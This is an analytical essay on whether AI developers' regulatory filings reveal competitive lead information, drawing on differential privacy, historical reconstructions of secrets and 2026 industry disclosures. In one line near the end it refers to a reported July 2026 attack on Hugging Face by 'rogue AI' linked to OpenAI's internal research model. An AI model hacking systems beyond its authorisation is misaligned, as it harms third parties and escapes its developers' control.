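Differential privacy is a way to limit how much a publication can reveal about any one person. The publisher adds random noise, so the same data could produce many different outputs. A procedure M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every output y and any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data,

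P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y]

Changing one person's data can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that you had cancer could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the output.

The composition rule gives the effect of several publications. If k procedures use independent noise and have privacy losses ε1 to εk, publishing all the results has a loss of at most

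ε = ε1 + ε2 + … + εk

In Steinke's proof, the probabilities of independent outputs multiply, so the factors e^ε multiply too and their exponents add. Ten publications with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 1, which could raise the observer's probability estimate from 50% to 73%. To keep the total at 0.1, the publisher would have to add ten times as much noise to each result.

The sum is a worst case. Steinke gives an example in which ten publications together lose the full amount, so no better guarantee is possible in general. But this happens only when all ten random errors fall in the same direction, about one time in 1,000.

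The rule also works when different organisations publish about the same people without consulting each other, as AI regulators do. But coarse statements don't meet its conditions, because they contain no random noise. An accurate record will say "Larkfield finished training between April and June" with probability 1 if Larkfield did finish then, and with probability 0 if it finished in March. No finite ε can bound the ratio of these probabilities. Differential privacy also hides one person among many, while Osmere wants to know about Larkfield in particular. Larkfield can't solve this by adding random errors to its own filings, because both states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

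Bits are a rough substitute for the composition rule, since two disclosures together can't contain more bits than the sum of their separate totals. In Example 1, the first record has 2 bits and the second about 2.23, but together they have only 2.92 because they partly repeat each other. An authority might hope to use this as a budget and allow each document a few harmless bits.

The budget wouldn't protect lead information, though, because it limits everything the documents contain rather than what they reveal about a particular question. Larkfield and Osmere each disclosed which half of the year they reached their milestone. Each disclosure contained one bit about its own developer and none about whether the two were level, which became clear only when someone combined them. Both disclosures would have fallen within a budget based on what each document reveals about the gap.

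### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Real filings will usually combine less neatly than the examples, partly because authorities use the same words for different quantities. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate a developer's private training data, including data it later discards. California's definition doesn't mention generating data. Suppose Larkfield uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 for generating data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, but California's may be only 8 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold. An observer who knew the EU figure and found no Californian transparency report might wrongly conclude that Larkfield had delayed its release.

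Errors also grow when an observer multiplies uncertain quantities. The guidelines offer a second formula for many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). If an observer knows both P and D only to within a factor of two, the estimate could be anywhere from a quarter of the true compute to four times the true compute. The formula doesn't suit every model. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the lack of a standard method.

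Long chains of inference have a similar problem. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. An observer who uses such a chain to narrow a rival's release to a two-month window can easily forget the 41% chance that at least one assumption is false.

Thresholds are particularly bad for ranking the leading developers. Suppose five developers have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold at 10^25 and the states' at 10^26 divide training runs into three ranges, and all five developers are in the top range, so they could be ranked in any of 120 orders. Ten more state laws with the same threshold would not reduce that number.

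A threshold can separate two developers only if it lies between them. If observers can see that Larkfield has passed 10^26 and Osmere hasn't, they know that Larkfield has the larger training run. If Osmere passes the threshold eight months later, they also learn that Osmere was eight months behind Larkfield in reaching that amount of compute. After that, they learn nothing more about either developer from the threshold. Frontier developers may already be well past both existing thresholds.

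Even the figures in stolen EU notifications might not show which company used more compute. Suppose Larkfield reports 3.0 × 10^26 operations and Osmere reports 2.4 × 10^26. With the permitted error of 30%, Larkfield's true figure could be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^26 and Osmere's between about 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^26, so Osmere may have used more compute than Larkfield.

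## When have outsiders reconstructed secrets from open records?

In the 1950s an economist used share prices to identify the hydrogen bomb's fuel. In the 1960s young physicists designed an atomic bomb from published literature, and more recently the US Census Bureau rebuilt millions of individual records from its own published tables. But American analysts in the 1950s also greatly overestimated the number of Soviet bombers from a few sightings. These cases aren't a fair sample, because people retell clever inferences that proved correct and usually forget wrong ones unless they had serious consequences.

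### The price of lithium

Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. He and his colleagues wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but the engineers wouldn't tell them. As Newhard recounts in *The stock market speaks* (2014), Alchian had four candidates: lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the companies that produced each one in a government yearbook, which took about ten minutes, and got their share prices from a broker. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

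He was right. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb fuelled by a solid lithium compound. The inference also passes the single-document test, since neither a list of metal producers nor a list of share prices reveals anything about a bomb. But it was a small inference, because picking one of four equally likely metals takes only 2 bits of information.

The memo is lost, so Newhard rebuilt the study from old newspapers. The company's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test, and reached $13.125 three weeks after it. They gained 461% in 1954, while those of three companies that produced the other metals gained between 61% and 64%.

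Alchian recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but they ended that year slightly below where they had started. If he wrote the memo in January, as he also recalled, he had much weaker evidence than he later thought.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, examined how weak the stock-price signal was by comparing the company's weekly returns in late 1953 with its average return from January to July. The rise was statistically significant for most of the period from mid-November to mid-December, but the result fell below the usual 95% standard when he ended the comparison period in June. After he adjusted for market-wide movements, only one week remained significant in the weekly data, though the daily evidence was stronger. When he included prices from after the bomb test in his estimate of normal returns, the rise was generally insignificant until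 the end of March 1954.

The shares might well have gone up without any bomb, because manufacturers were also buying more lithium for grease and ceramics. On 30 November 1953 the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents the year before.

More was also already public than the story suggests. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. A memo written in January would have preceded the newspaper article by less than a month. Newhard thinks some of the rise in the stock price before the test may have come from people trading on inside information, which was still legal. If so, the price Alchian studied partly reflected leaked information.

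### A bomb from the library

In spring 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified government records, has published the surviving records of the project, known as the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore assigned it to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use only unclassified sources and had to communicate with their oversight committee in writing, so that no one's facial expressions would give anything away.

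The team chose an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. They admitted they could have finished a simpler uranium bomb much sooner, but implosion had more potential and was a more appealing problem. By December 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

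Nobody built the bomb, so the check on its design was an expert's opinion. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Two Livermore reviewers were apparently less satisfied. The Nuclear Museum quotes their finding that the laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the team didn't have, disagreed with the team's. Censors have blacked out so much of their critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

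Unlike the wartime scientists who built the first bombs, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also unusually able, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Designing a bomb cost less than making the plutonium for it. The report's estimate for a plutonium plant was about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run it.

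Their problem was also easier in two ways than the one facing a rival AI developer. Any working design would do, so they didn't have to recover the American one, and they could use physics to test their ideas as they went. If Osmere wants to know when Larkfield will release its next model, only one answer is right, and Osmere can't use an equation to check its guess.

Knowing that something is possible could help in AI, though. If a filing confirmed that Larkfield had achieved a new capability, Osmere would know that it was worth looking for a way to achieve it too.

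### Ninety-seven million census records

The census provides the best evidence, because the Census Bureau tried to reconstruct confidential records from its own publications and could compare the results with the originals. The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. It had protected tables of totals less than individual records because it assumed the tables were safer.

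In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 2010 census tables to rebuild a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of 308.7 million people. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. No table fully described this person, but one showed that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic.

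Larger blocks need software, but the principle is the same. Each published total is a sum over unknown records, so each one adds an equation, and a program searches for a set of records that satisfies them all. The researchers then calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. With ages sorted into 38 groups, only one solution was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could do the same calculation from public data and would then know which blocks had only one solution.

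With 32 tables, the solution was unique for 82.9 million people. Adding two tables about race made it unique for another 14.3 million. This is an example of the common refinement on real data, and the two extra tables would have looked harmless to anyone who checked them separately.

The reconstruction was exact only for the file the bureau had used to make its tables. The bureau had first swapped some households between areas to protect them, and the attack didn't undo the swaps. Compared with the unswapped records, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched by age group and 46.6% by exact age.

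### Was it better than guessing?

The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers linked them to commercial data containing people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. This produced 166.1 million possible identifications, of which 68.5 million (41%) were correct.

Critics had already objected to earlier versions of these results. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) pointed out that the bureau hadn't compared its success with chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct for 77.8% of people. Together, these guesses would match 40.9% of the time, not far below the 46.5% the bureau had reported for its reconstruction.

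Abowd and colleagues reply that this method inflates the score by letting many guesses match the same real person. But their own national figures support part of the criticism. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 45.9% of the possible identifications, so on average it did better than the reconstruction.

The reconstruction did far better for people who differed from their neighbours. In blocks with a unique solution, the researchers picked out about 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one in their block and whose combination of sex and age group nobody else there shared. Given accurate names and ages, the attack made an identification for 2.4 million of them, and about 95% of these were correct. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was correct for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was correct for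 20%.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. The calculation of how far reconstructions can differ answers this objection for the 97 million people in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. It also shows that, across the whole country, two reconstructions could differ in at most about a fifth of their records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) adds that correcting the mathematics in Muralidhar's analysis gives results similar to the bureau's.

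Still, the bureau showed that there was a risk, but did not find that anyone had exploited it. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers, though a competent attacker might not have announced it.

The dispute is about the baseline test, and both sides are partly right. The reconstruction added little to what one could guess from the neighbourhood for most people, but a great deal for the exceptions. AI filings could easily follow the same pattern. An observer who always guesses that last year's leader is still ahead will usually be right, so on average the filings may seem to add nothing. They would matter when an unexpected developer pulled ahead, which is when a rival would most want to know.

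But the census attack had far more material than Larkfield's filings could provide. The 34 tables contained about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas, or 16 for every person.

### Sixty bombers, or ten

In July 1955 the Soviet Union showed off its new heavy bombers at an air show. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the same ten aircraft flew over the reviewing stand six times, and Americans extrapolated Soviet production rates from the display.

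Extrapolation makes such a mistake worse. Suppose an observer sees the same ten bombers fly past six times and counts 60, assumes that the factories built them in a year, and expects the same output for another four years. The observer would forecast a total of 300 bombers, while the correct count would have given 50, so an error of 50 grows to 250. These figures are illustrative, but the real estimates went wrong in much the same way.

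By 1956 the US Air Force was claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons, a new type of bomber. That July, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. Those flights didn't cover the whole country, but later ones confirmed that the "bomber gap" didn't exist. The Soviet Union only ever built about 125 Bisons, so the Air Force had counted most of them several years before they were built.

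The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that analysts later blamed Soviet deception at the air show, but it also describes a deeper problem. The structure of Soviet weapons programmes was among the country's best-kept secrets, so analysts who saw the finished aircraft had little evidence about the programmes behind them and relied on an assumption instead.

An observer of AI developers could make the same mistake. Osmere treats an amended safety plan as a sign that Larkfield will soon release a model. If Larkfield learned this, it could mislead Osmere by publishing an amendment when it had no release coming. The amendment could be a genuine improvement to the plan, so Larkfield wouldn't have to make a false statement.

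### Mapping China's AI developers

China's public filing lists have already let outsiders try this kind of reconstruction on AI. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, covering both generative AI services and the algorithms that companies use to generate text, images, sound and video. Each record contains little information, but together they gave a useful picture of who was building what, where and roughly when.

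Qian found that private companies dominated and state-owned ones played a secondary role. Five provinces accounted for more than 80% of the models. Most of the leading developers worked on specialised commercial products, such as virtual presenters for online shopping, and only a minority, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, focused on large general-purpose text models. The lists also showed a wave of filings in the months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Together, the filings form a mosaic that contradicts the common picture of a single national race directed from Beijing.

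The lists were nearly useless for judging who was ahead. A single "DeepSeek" entry covers both V3 and R1, which are different models. The lists also omit military work. Review times vary, usually from two to five months, so the dates are too rough to measure a gap of a few months between two developers.

Even the number of filings is misleading, because dozens of cities pay developers between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each one. A city may have many filings because it has many good engineers or because its subsidy is generous.

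The worst error would be misjudging the rate of change. New filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released a series of updated models that year, none of which needed a new entry. Someone with only the lists might have concluded that the companies were slowing down too. Qian avoided this mistake because she could compare the lists with the companies' public announcements, but there would be no such announcements for internal models.

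In 2023 China limited foreign access to commercial databases after US researchers had drawn on them. Anyone who paid could have read those records, so the government was presumably worried about what foreigners could learn by combining them. The restriction applied the mosaic doctrine to a whole collection, without a court having to decide whether any particular record was dangerous. Yet China's internet regulator has kept publishing its lists of AI services, perhaps because officials decided that lists without versions or test results reveal little.

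### Why some reconstructions worked

The successes had some things in common that the bomber estimate lacked.

| Case | What the observer had to find | How the observer could check it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | One of four metals | Not until the government released the facts | Good news about ordinary lithium sales |
| Nth Country | Any design that would work | Physics, then Livermore's experts | Hints from laboratory staff |
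| Census | The records behind the tables | By calculating whether other solutions fit | Swapped households |
| Bomber gap | The size and growth of a fleet | Not until the U-2 flights | A staged display |
| China's lists | Who was building what, and where | Partly, from company announcements | Subsidies and missing updates |

Alchian's evidence was thin, but he had a short list of possible answers, so it only had to favour one metal over three others. He couldn't have used it to work out how many bombs the government planned to build. For AI, "has Larkfield started testing a new model?" also has a short list of possible answers, while "how much compute did it use?" is closer to the question about the number of bombs.

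Outsiders can also reconstruct a secret only if the evidence depends on it. Census totals are sums of the hidden records, so changing a record changes a total. But the display at an air show depends only on which aircraft the organisers choose to fly, and how often. Many AI filings fall between these two cases. Larkfield must notify the European Commission if it trains a large enough model, but the wording of its safety plan depends partly on the company's lawyers.

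More documents help only if they are independent. A second air show staged by the same organisers would have made the bomber estimate look better supported but no more accurate. The U-2 photographs settled the question because the Soviet authorities hadn't arranged them. Likewise, an electricity permit may be more useful than three filings that Larkfield copied from the same internal memo.

Cost was rarely the main obstacle. Alchian needed a yearbook and a broker, and the census attack used commercial software. Language models should lower the cost of the clerical work further, for example by searching thousands of county permits for a developer's name. That would let less capable and less patient observers attempt these reconstructions. But it wouldn't supply facts that the records leave out. For example, observers couldn't have split DeepSeek's single entry into its separate models by reading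 more records.

The successful reconstructions also concerned facts that didn't change during the work. The census recorded the population on a single day, and the bomb fuel that Alchian identified from share prices was fixed. The bomber estimate got a rate of production wrong, and China's lists would have misled their readers about the pace of development. Anyone using AI filings to judge how fast a lead is changing also has to estimate a rate, which is harder, and has to do it before the answer goes out of date.

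## What would the filings add to what rivals already know?

Developers have recently volunteered information that helps outside observers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published scores for three AI models it had never released, though none of the four disclosure regimes required this. The filings would therefore add to what rivals know only if they contained information that developers don't already volunteer and outsiders can't already work out.

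### The baseline in late 2026

A competitor can buy access to a released model and test it, so the developer's claims about it are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran its own tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and most of the scores that developers had reported closely matched its results. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

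The index's scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-point range represents about six months of progress.

Outsiders also estimate hardware. Broadcom, which manufactures Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from electricity. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and by 1.08 to include cooling and other overheads. An H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.4 kilowatts by this method, so Larkfield's 150 megawatts would run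 about 109,000 of them.

Measuring the power supply of data centres reveals less about Chinese developers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes what practitioners said at an AI conference in Shanghai. They put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading ones and said frontier training still relied largely on foreign hardware, which Chinese companies reach through offshore partners. Measurements of every data centre in China could therefore miss the one used to train a frontier model, because it may be in another country.

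Financial accounts show how fast a company's resources are growing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If both trends continued, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so investors and rivals can expect regular figures. But rivals can't tell from spending figures how much of the hardware trains new models and how much serves customers. They are more likely to learn that from an engineer who changes jobs, within the limits of trade-secret law.

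The newest part of what rivals already know is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. His counterpart at Anthropic replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

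The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quickly drew conclusions about OpenAI's methods. He noticed that the loss had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time had come from later stages of training. He also concluded that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He passes on a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. A rival deciding where to put its researchers would find his conclusions more useful than most of a transparency report.

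Readers can't use the curves to rank the two companies, however. Anthropic's newest internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which Anthropic doesn't have. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

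### How wrong are outside estimates?

Epoch AI gives each of its training compute estimates one of three labels, and each label has a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Label | Stated range | Highest value ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 9 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 100 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 961 |

GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of its training time and hardware.

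The arithmetic is reliable. When Epoch AI calculated the size of an early language model from its published design, it got 210 million parameters, and the developers had reported 213 million. The errors come from missing facts. For GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, Epoch knew the model was trained on ten trillion tokens but had to use someone else's guess of 200 billion parameters. It estimated the training compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

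Even a very coarse filing would narrow that range. If the European Commission listed such a model as having passed 10^25 FLOP, the range would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 12. An EU notification would shrink it to a factor of less than two, because the permitted error is 30%.

True values are seldom published, so it is hard to say whether Epoch's ranges are the right width. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, provided a partial check in December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. In the comments on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov compared this with his published guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. He now thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26, which would make his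 guess at least three times too high. He cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

A threefold error would be respectable for an outsider. But McCandlish didn't name any models, and Nesov points out that the statement could be true even if the larger ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. The check is therefore weak, and it comes from a single guess.

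The statement also casts doubt on another of Epoch's methods, which estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This assumes that developers get roughly similar results from similar amounts of compute. If Anthropic has become much more efficient than its rivals, the method will overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's models.

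### What do the public filings add?

California's transparency reports are due on or before a model's release, when rivals will soon be able to test the model themselves. The basic items will be obvious to any customer within an hour. The risk summaries that large developers must add could reveal more, but a California Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for them. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

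| Public document | Timing | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | A release date that customers can see | Summary of dangerous abilities, often already in the system card |
| California framework | Date of each material change | How the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but no forecast |
| EU training-content summary | None beyond the release date | Indirect clues from the data |

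Companies have volunteered much more than this. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described two models used inside the company, including "Model 2", which was for internal use only. The report and its related documents ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that Model 2 was probably the best model in the world at the time and that much of what the report disclosed was voluntary. California's law doesn't require a developer to tell the public about an unreleased model or publish its scores.

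The EU's training-content summaries may eventually add to what rivals know. As of March 2026, leading developers hadn't published any, though Blankvoort and colleagues mention that some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

The existence of a transparency report can still reveal something about a model. California requires one only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold but did not say which. If Anthropic published reports only where the law required them, readers could tell which of its models exceeded the threshold. This is a mosaic effect because neither the statement nor the report reveals a model's compute on its own. Anthropic could prevent it by publishing the same information for every model, as many developers already do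 in their system cards.

The threshold is a bigger problem for anyone trying to identify the leader. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Rivals would then learn most from the state filings about developers who need a lot of compute, and least about the most efficient one. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the law.

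Incidents can also fall outside a disclosure law. California's law didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Rivals and other outsiders still learned something about OpenAI's internal research model from the attack, without a filing.

### How far ahead are the models nobody outside can use?

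Anthropic's December figures allow a direct comparison between its released and unreleased models at the time. The scores below are on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

| Month in 2026 | Newest released model | Its score | Internal model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

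Anthropic's internal model from September was already better than Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though 机器之心 puts the release in September. The public was therefore at least six to ten weeks behind Anthropic's staff. By November the gap was larger, at 6.9 points. Anthropic's released models gained about 1.9 points a month between June and November, so that gap equals three to four months of progress.

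The difference in how fast the scores rose is more striking. Between August and November, the internal scores rose by 10.5 points and the released ones by 4.8. A competitor who tested every Claude model on the day it came out would have underestimated Anthropic's internal progress by more than half. There are only three pairs of scores, and a difference of a point or two may be noise, but a gap of 5.7 points is harder to dismiss.

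A general score can also hide an internal model's strengths. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a rival who learned only its index score would have underestimated its importance.

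California's internal-use summaries are supposed to cover this kind of model. A summary sent on 30 September could have described the August and September models nine weeks before Anthropic published their scores. An intelligence service with a copy would have had a real head start, but a competitor would have gained nothing from the filing.

A summary might not have revealed Anthropic's three internal models. The law does not specify what a summary must contain, and it covers only models above 10^26 operations. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the three models qualify. Model 2 was public knowledge by late August, so a stolen summary that mentioned only Model 2 would have failed the baseline test.

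The EU's risk-tier forecasts ought to be more useful to rivals, because they are about models that may not exist yet. Here too, companies sometimes announce their plans. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. Nesov expects the run to start in January 2027 and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, having earlier expected 6 × 10^27 at a lower numerical precision. A thief who stole the EU notification would learn little from its date, but its compute figure would be much better than Nesov's guess, which has just changed by a factor of four.

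Observers know least about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show this and that direct evidence from inside AI companies is needed. Some outside reviewers have seen such evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of Anthropic's public reports relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR later separately assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

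These reviews suggest that the regulator may not always be the best target. Before Anthropic released its loss curve, Nathan Calvin suspected, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, that the unredacted version of METR's assessment already contained the same figures, though he said he had no inside information. But a reviewer who asks a developer two dozen specific questions will probably get more precise answers than a state office that accepts whatever summary it receives.

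### Ranking, gap and rate of change

The filings barely help rivals rank released models. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A competitor can run a fairer comparison itself. It can't do so for the unreleased models, and even Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's. An intelligence service that held both companies' internal-use summaries might be able to tell which company was ahead, if the summaries described the models in comparable terms.

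The stolen EU notifications would improve the most on outsiders' estimates. They would give an intelligence service two dated compute figures, each accurate to within 30%, while outsiders may be wrong by a factor of three or more. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and a poorer one than it used to be if Kaplan is right about efficiency. The risk-tier forecasts are about ability itself, but each developer defines its own tiers. A competitor would get neither the compute figures nor the forecasts, and at most would learn from an official list that some little-known developer has passed a threshold.

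Even the company that builds the models has trouble measuring how fast they are improving. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic tried to measure the jump in ability that came with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year; if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the old trend, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on the piece. So even with all its own data, Anthropic could have reported almost any rate from 14 to 67 points a year in the spring.

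A series of quarterly summaries would give an intelligence service more dated data points, including some from models that are never released, and that is the only real remedy for this problem. Successive risk-tier forecasts would also reveal changes in a developer's pace. If Larkfield forecast in March that it would reach its third tier in December, and in June that it would get there in September, its engineers have evidently sped up, whatever the third tier means.

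| Lead information | Baseline | What a competitor gains | What an intelligence service gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of released models | Direct tests, indices, system cards | Almost nothing | Little, mainly extra test results from EU model reports |
| Ranking of unreleased models | Scores that a few developers publish | A hint from an amended framework | Possibly a lot, from internal-use summaries that describe specific models |
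| Size of the gap | Index scores, estimates of chips and power, accounts | Whether a model has passed a threshold, useful mostly for obscure developers | Compute to within 30%, from EU notifications |
| Rate of change | Trends in released models, volunteered loss curves | Little, since release dates are already public | Probably the most, from successive forecasts and summaries |

The last column depends on theft and on the filings being informative, and it varies by company. The filings would add more about Google or xAI than about Anthropic and OpenAI if Google and xAI publish nothing comparable about their internal models. They would add nothing about a Chinese developer that files only in China.

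### Is a redundant filing still useful?

A filing that only confirms a common rumour could still help an observer, because a company can be punished for lying in a filing. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow its own framework. Employees who report such violations have legal protection.

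For example, suppose Osmere has heard that Larkfield's unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this is true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Larkfield then hints in an interview that it is. Companies like to sound impressive, so Osmere reckons that Larkfield would be only twice as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. That doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the claim appeared in a legally required report instead, Osmere might reckon that Larkfield would be 18 times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. The odds would then rise to 27 to 1, or a 96% chance.

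This would pass the baseline test, even though the sentence makes no new claim. It could affect what Osmere does, since a company may be willing to spend billions on a near-certainty but not on a 75% chance.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the penalty is a good reason to believe the filing. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, the $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of compute and infrastructure. The possibility of a whistleblower or an investors' lawsuit is probably a better deterrent to lying. A careful developer also doesn't need to lie, because it can write something true but uninformative, or redact the sentence.

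Outsiders also seem willing to revise their views based on statements that aren't backed by legal penalties. McCandlish made his statement about compute on social media, and Nesov was reworking his estimates within a day. Apparently it was enough that Anthropic had a reputation to protect and would be embarrassed if its filings later contradicted the statement. For released models, a competitor can also confirm most claims by running the test itself.

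Confirmation would be most valuable for claims that nobody outside the company can test, such as what an internal model can do and when the next one will be ready. But the filings that could confirm these claims are confidential. Osmere would have to steal them, whereas an intelligence service might already have the rumour, the filing and a source inside the company.

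## Would a sharper estimate make rivals race harder?

It depends mostly on what the estimate shows. A company that learns it is just behind has a reason to speed up and cut corners, while one that learns it is far behind has less to gain from doing so. Mathematical models of such races give different answers, largely because they are based on different assumptions about luck and about how quickly each side notices when the other slows down. None of the models includes the filings that AI developers make under disclosure laws.

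### Speed against safety

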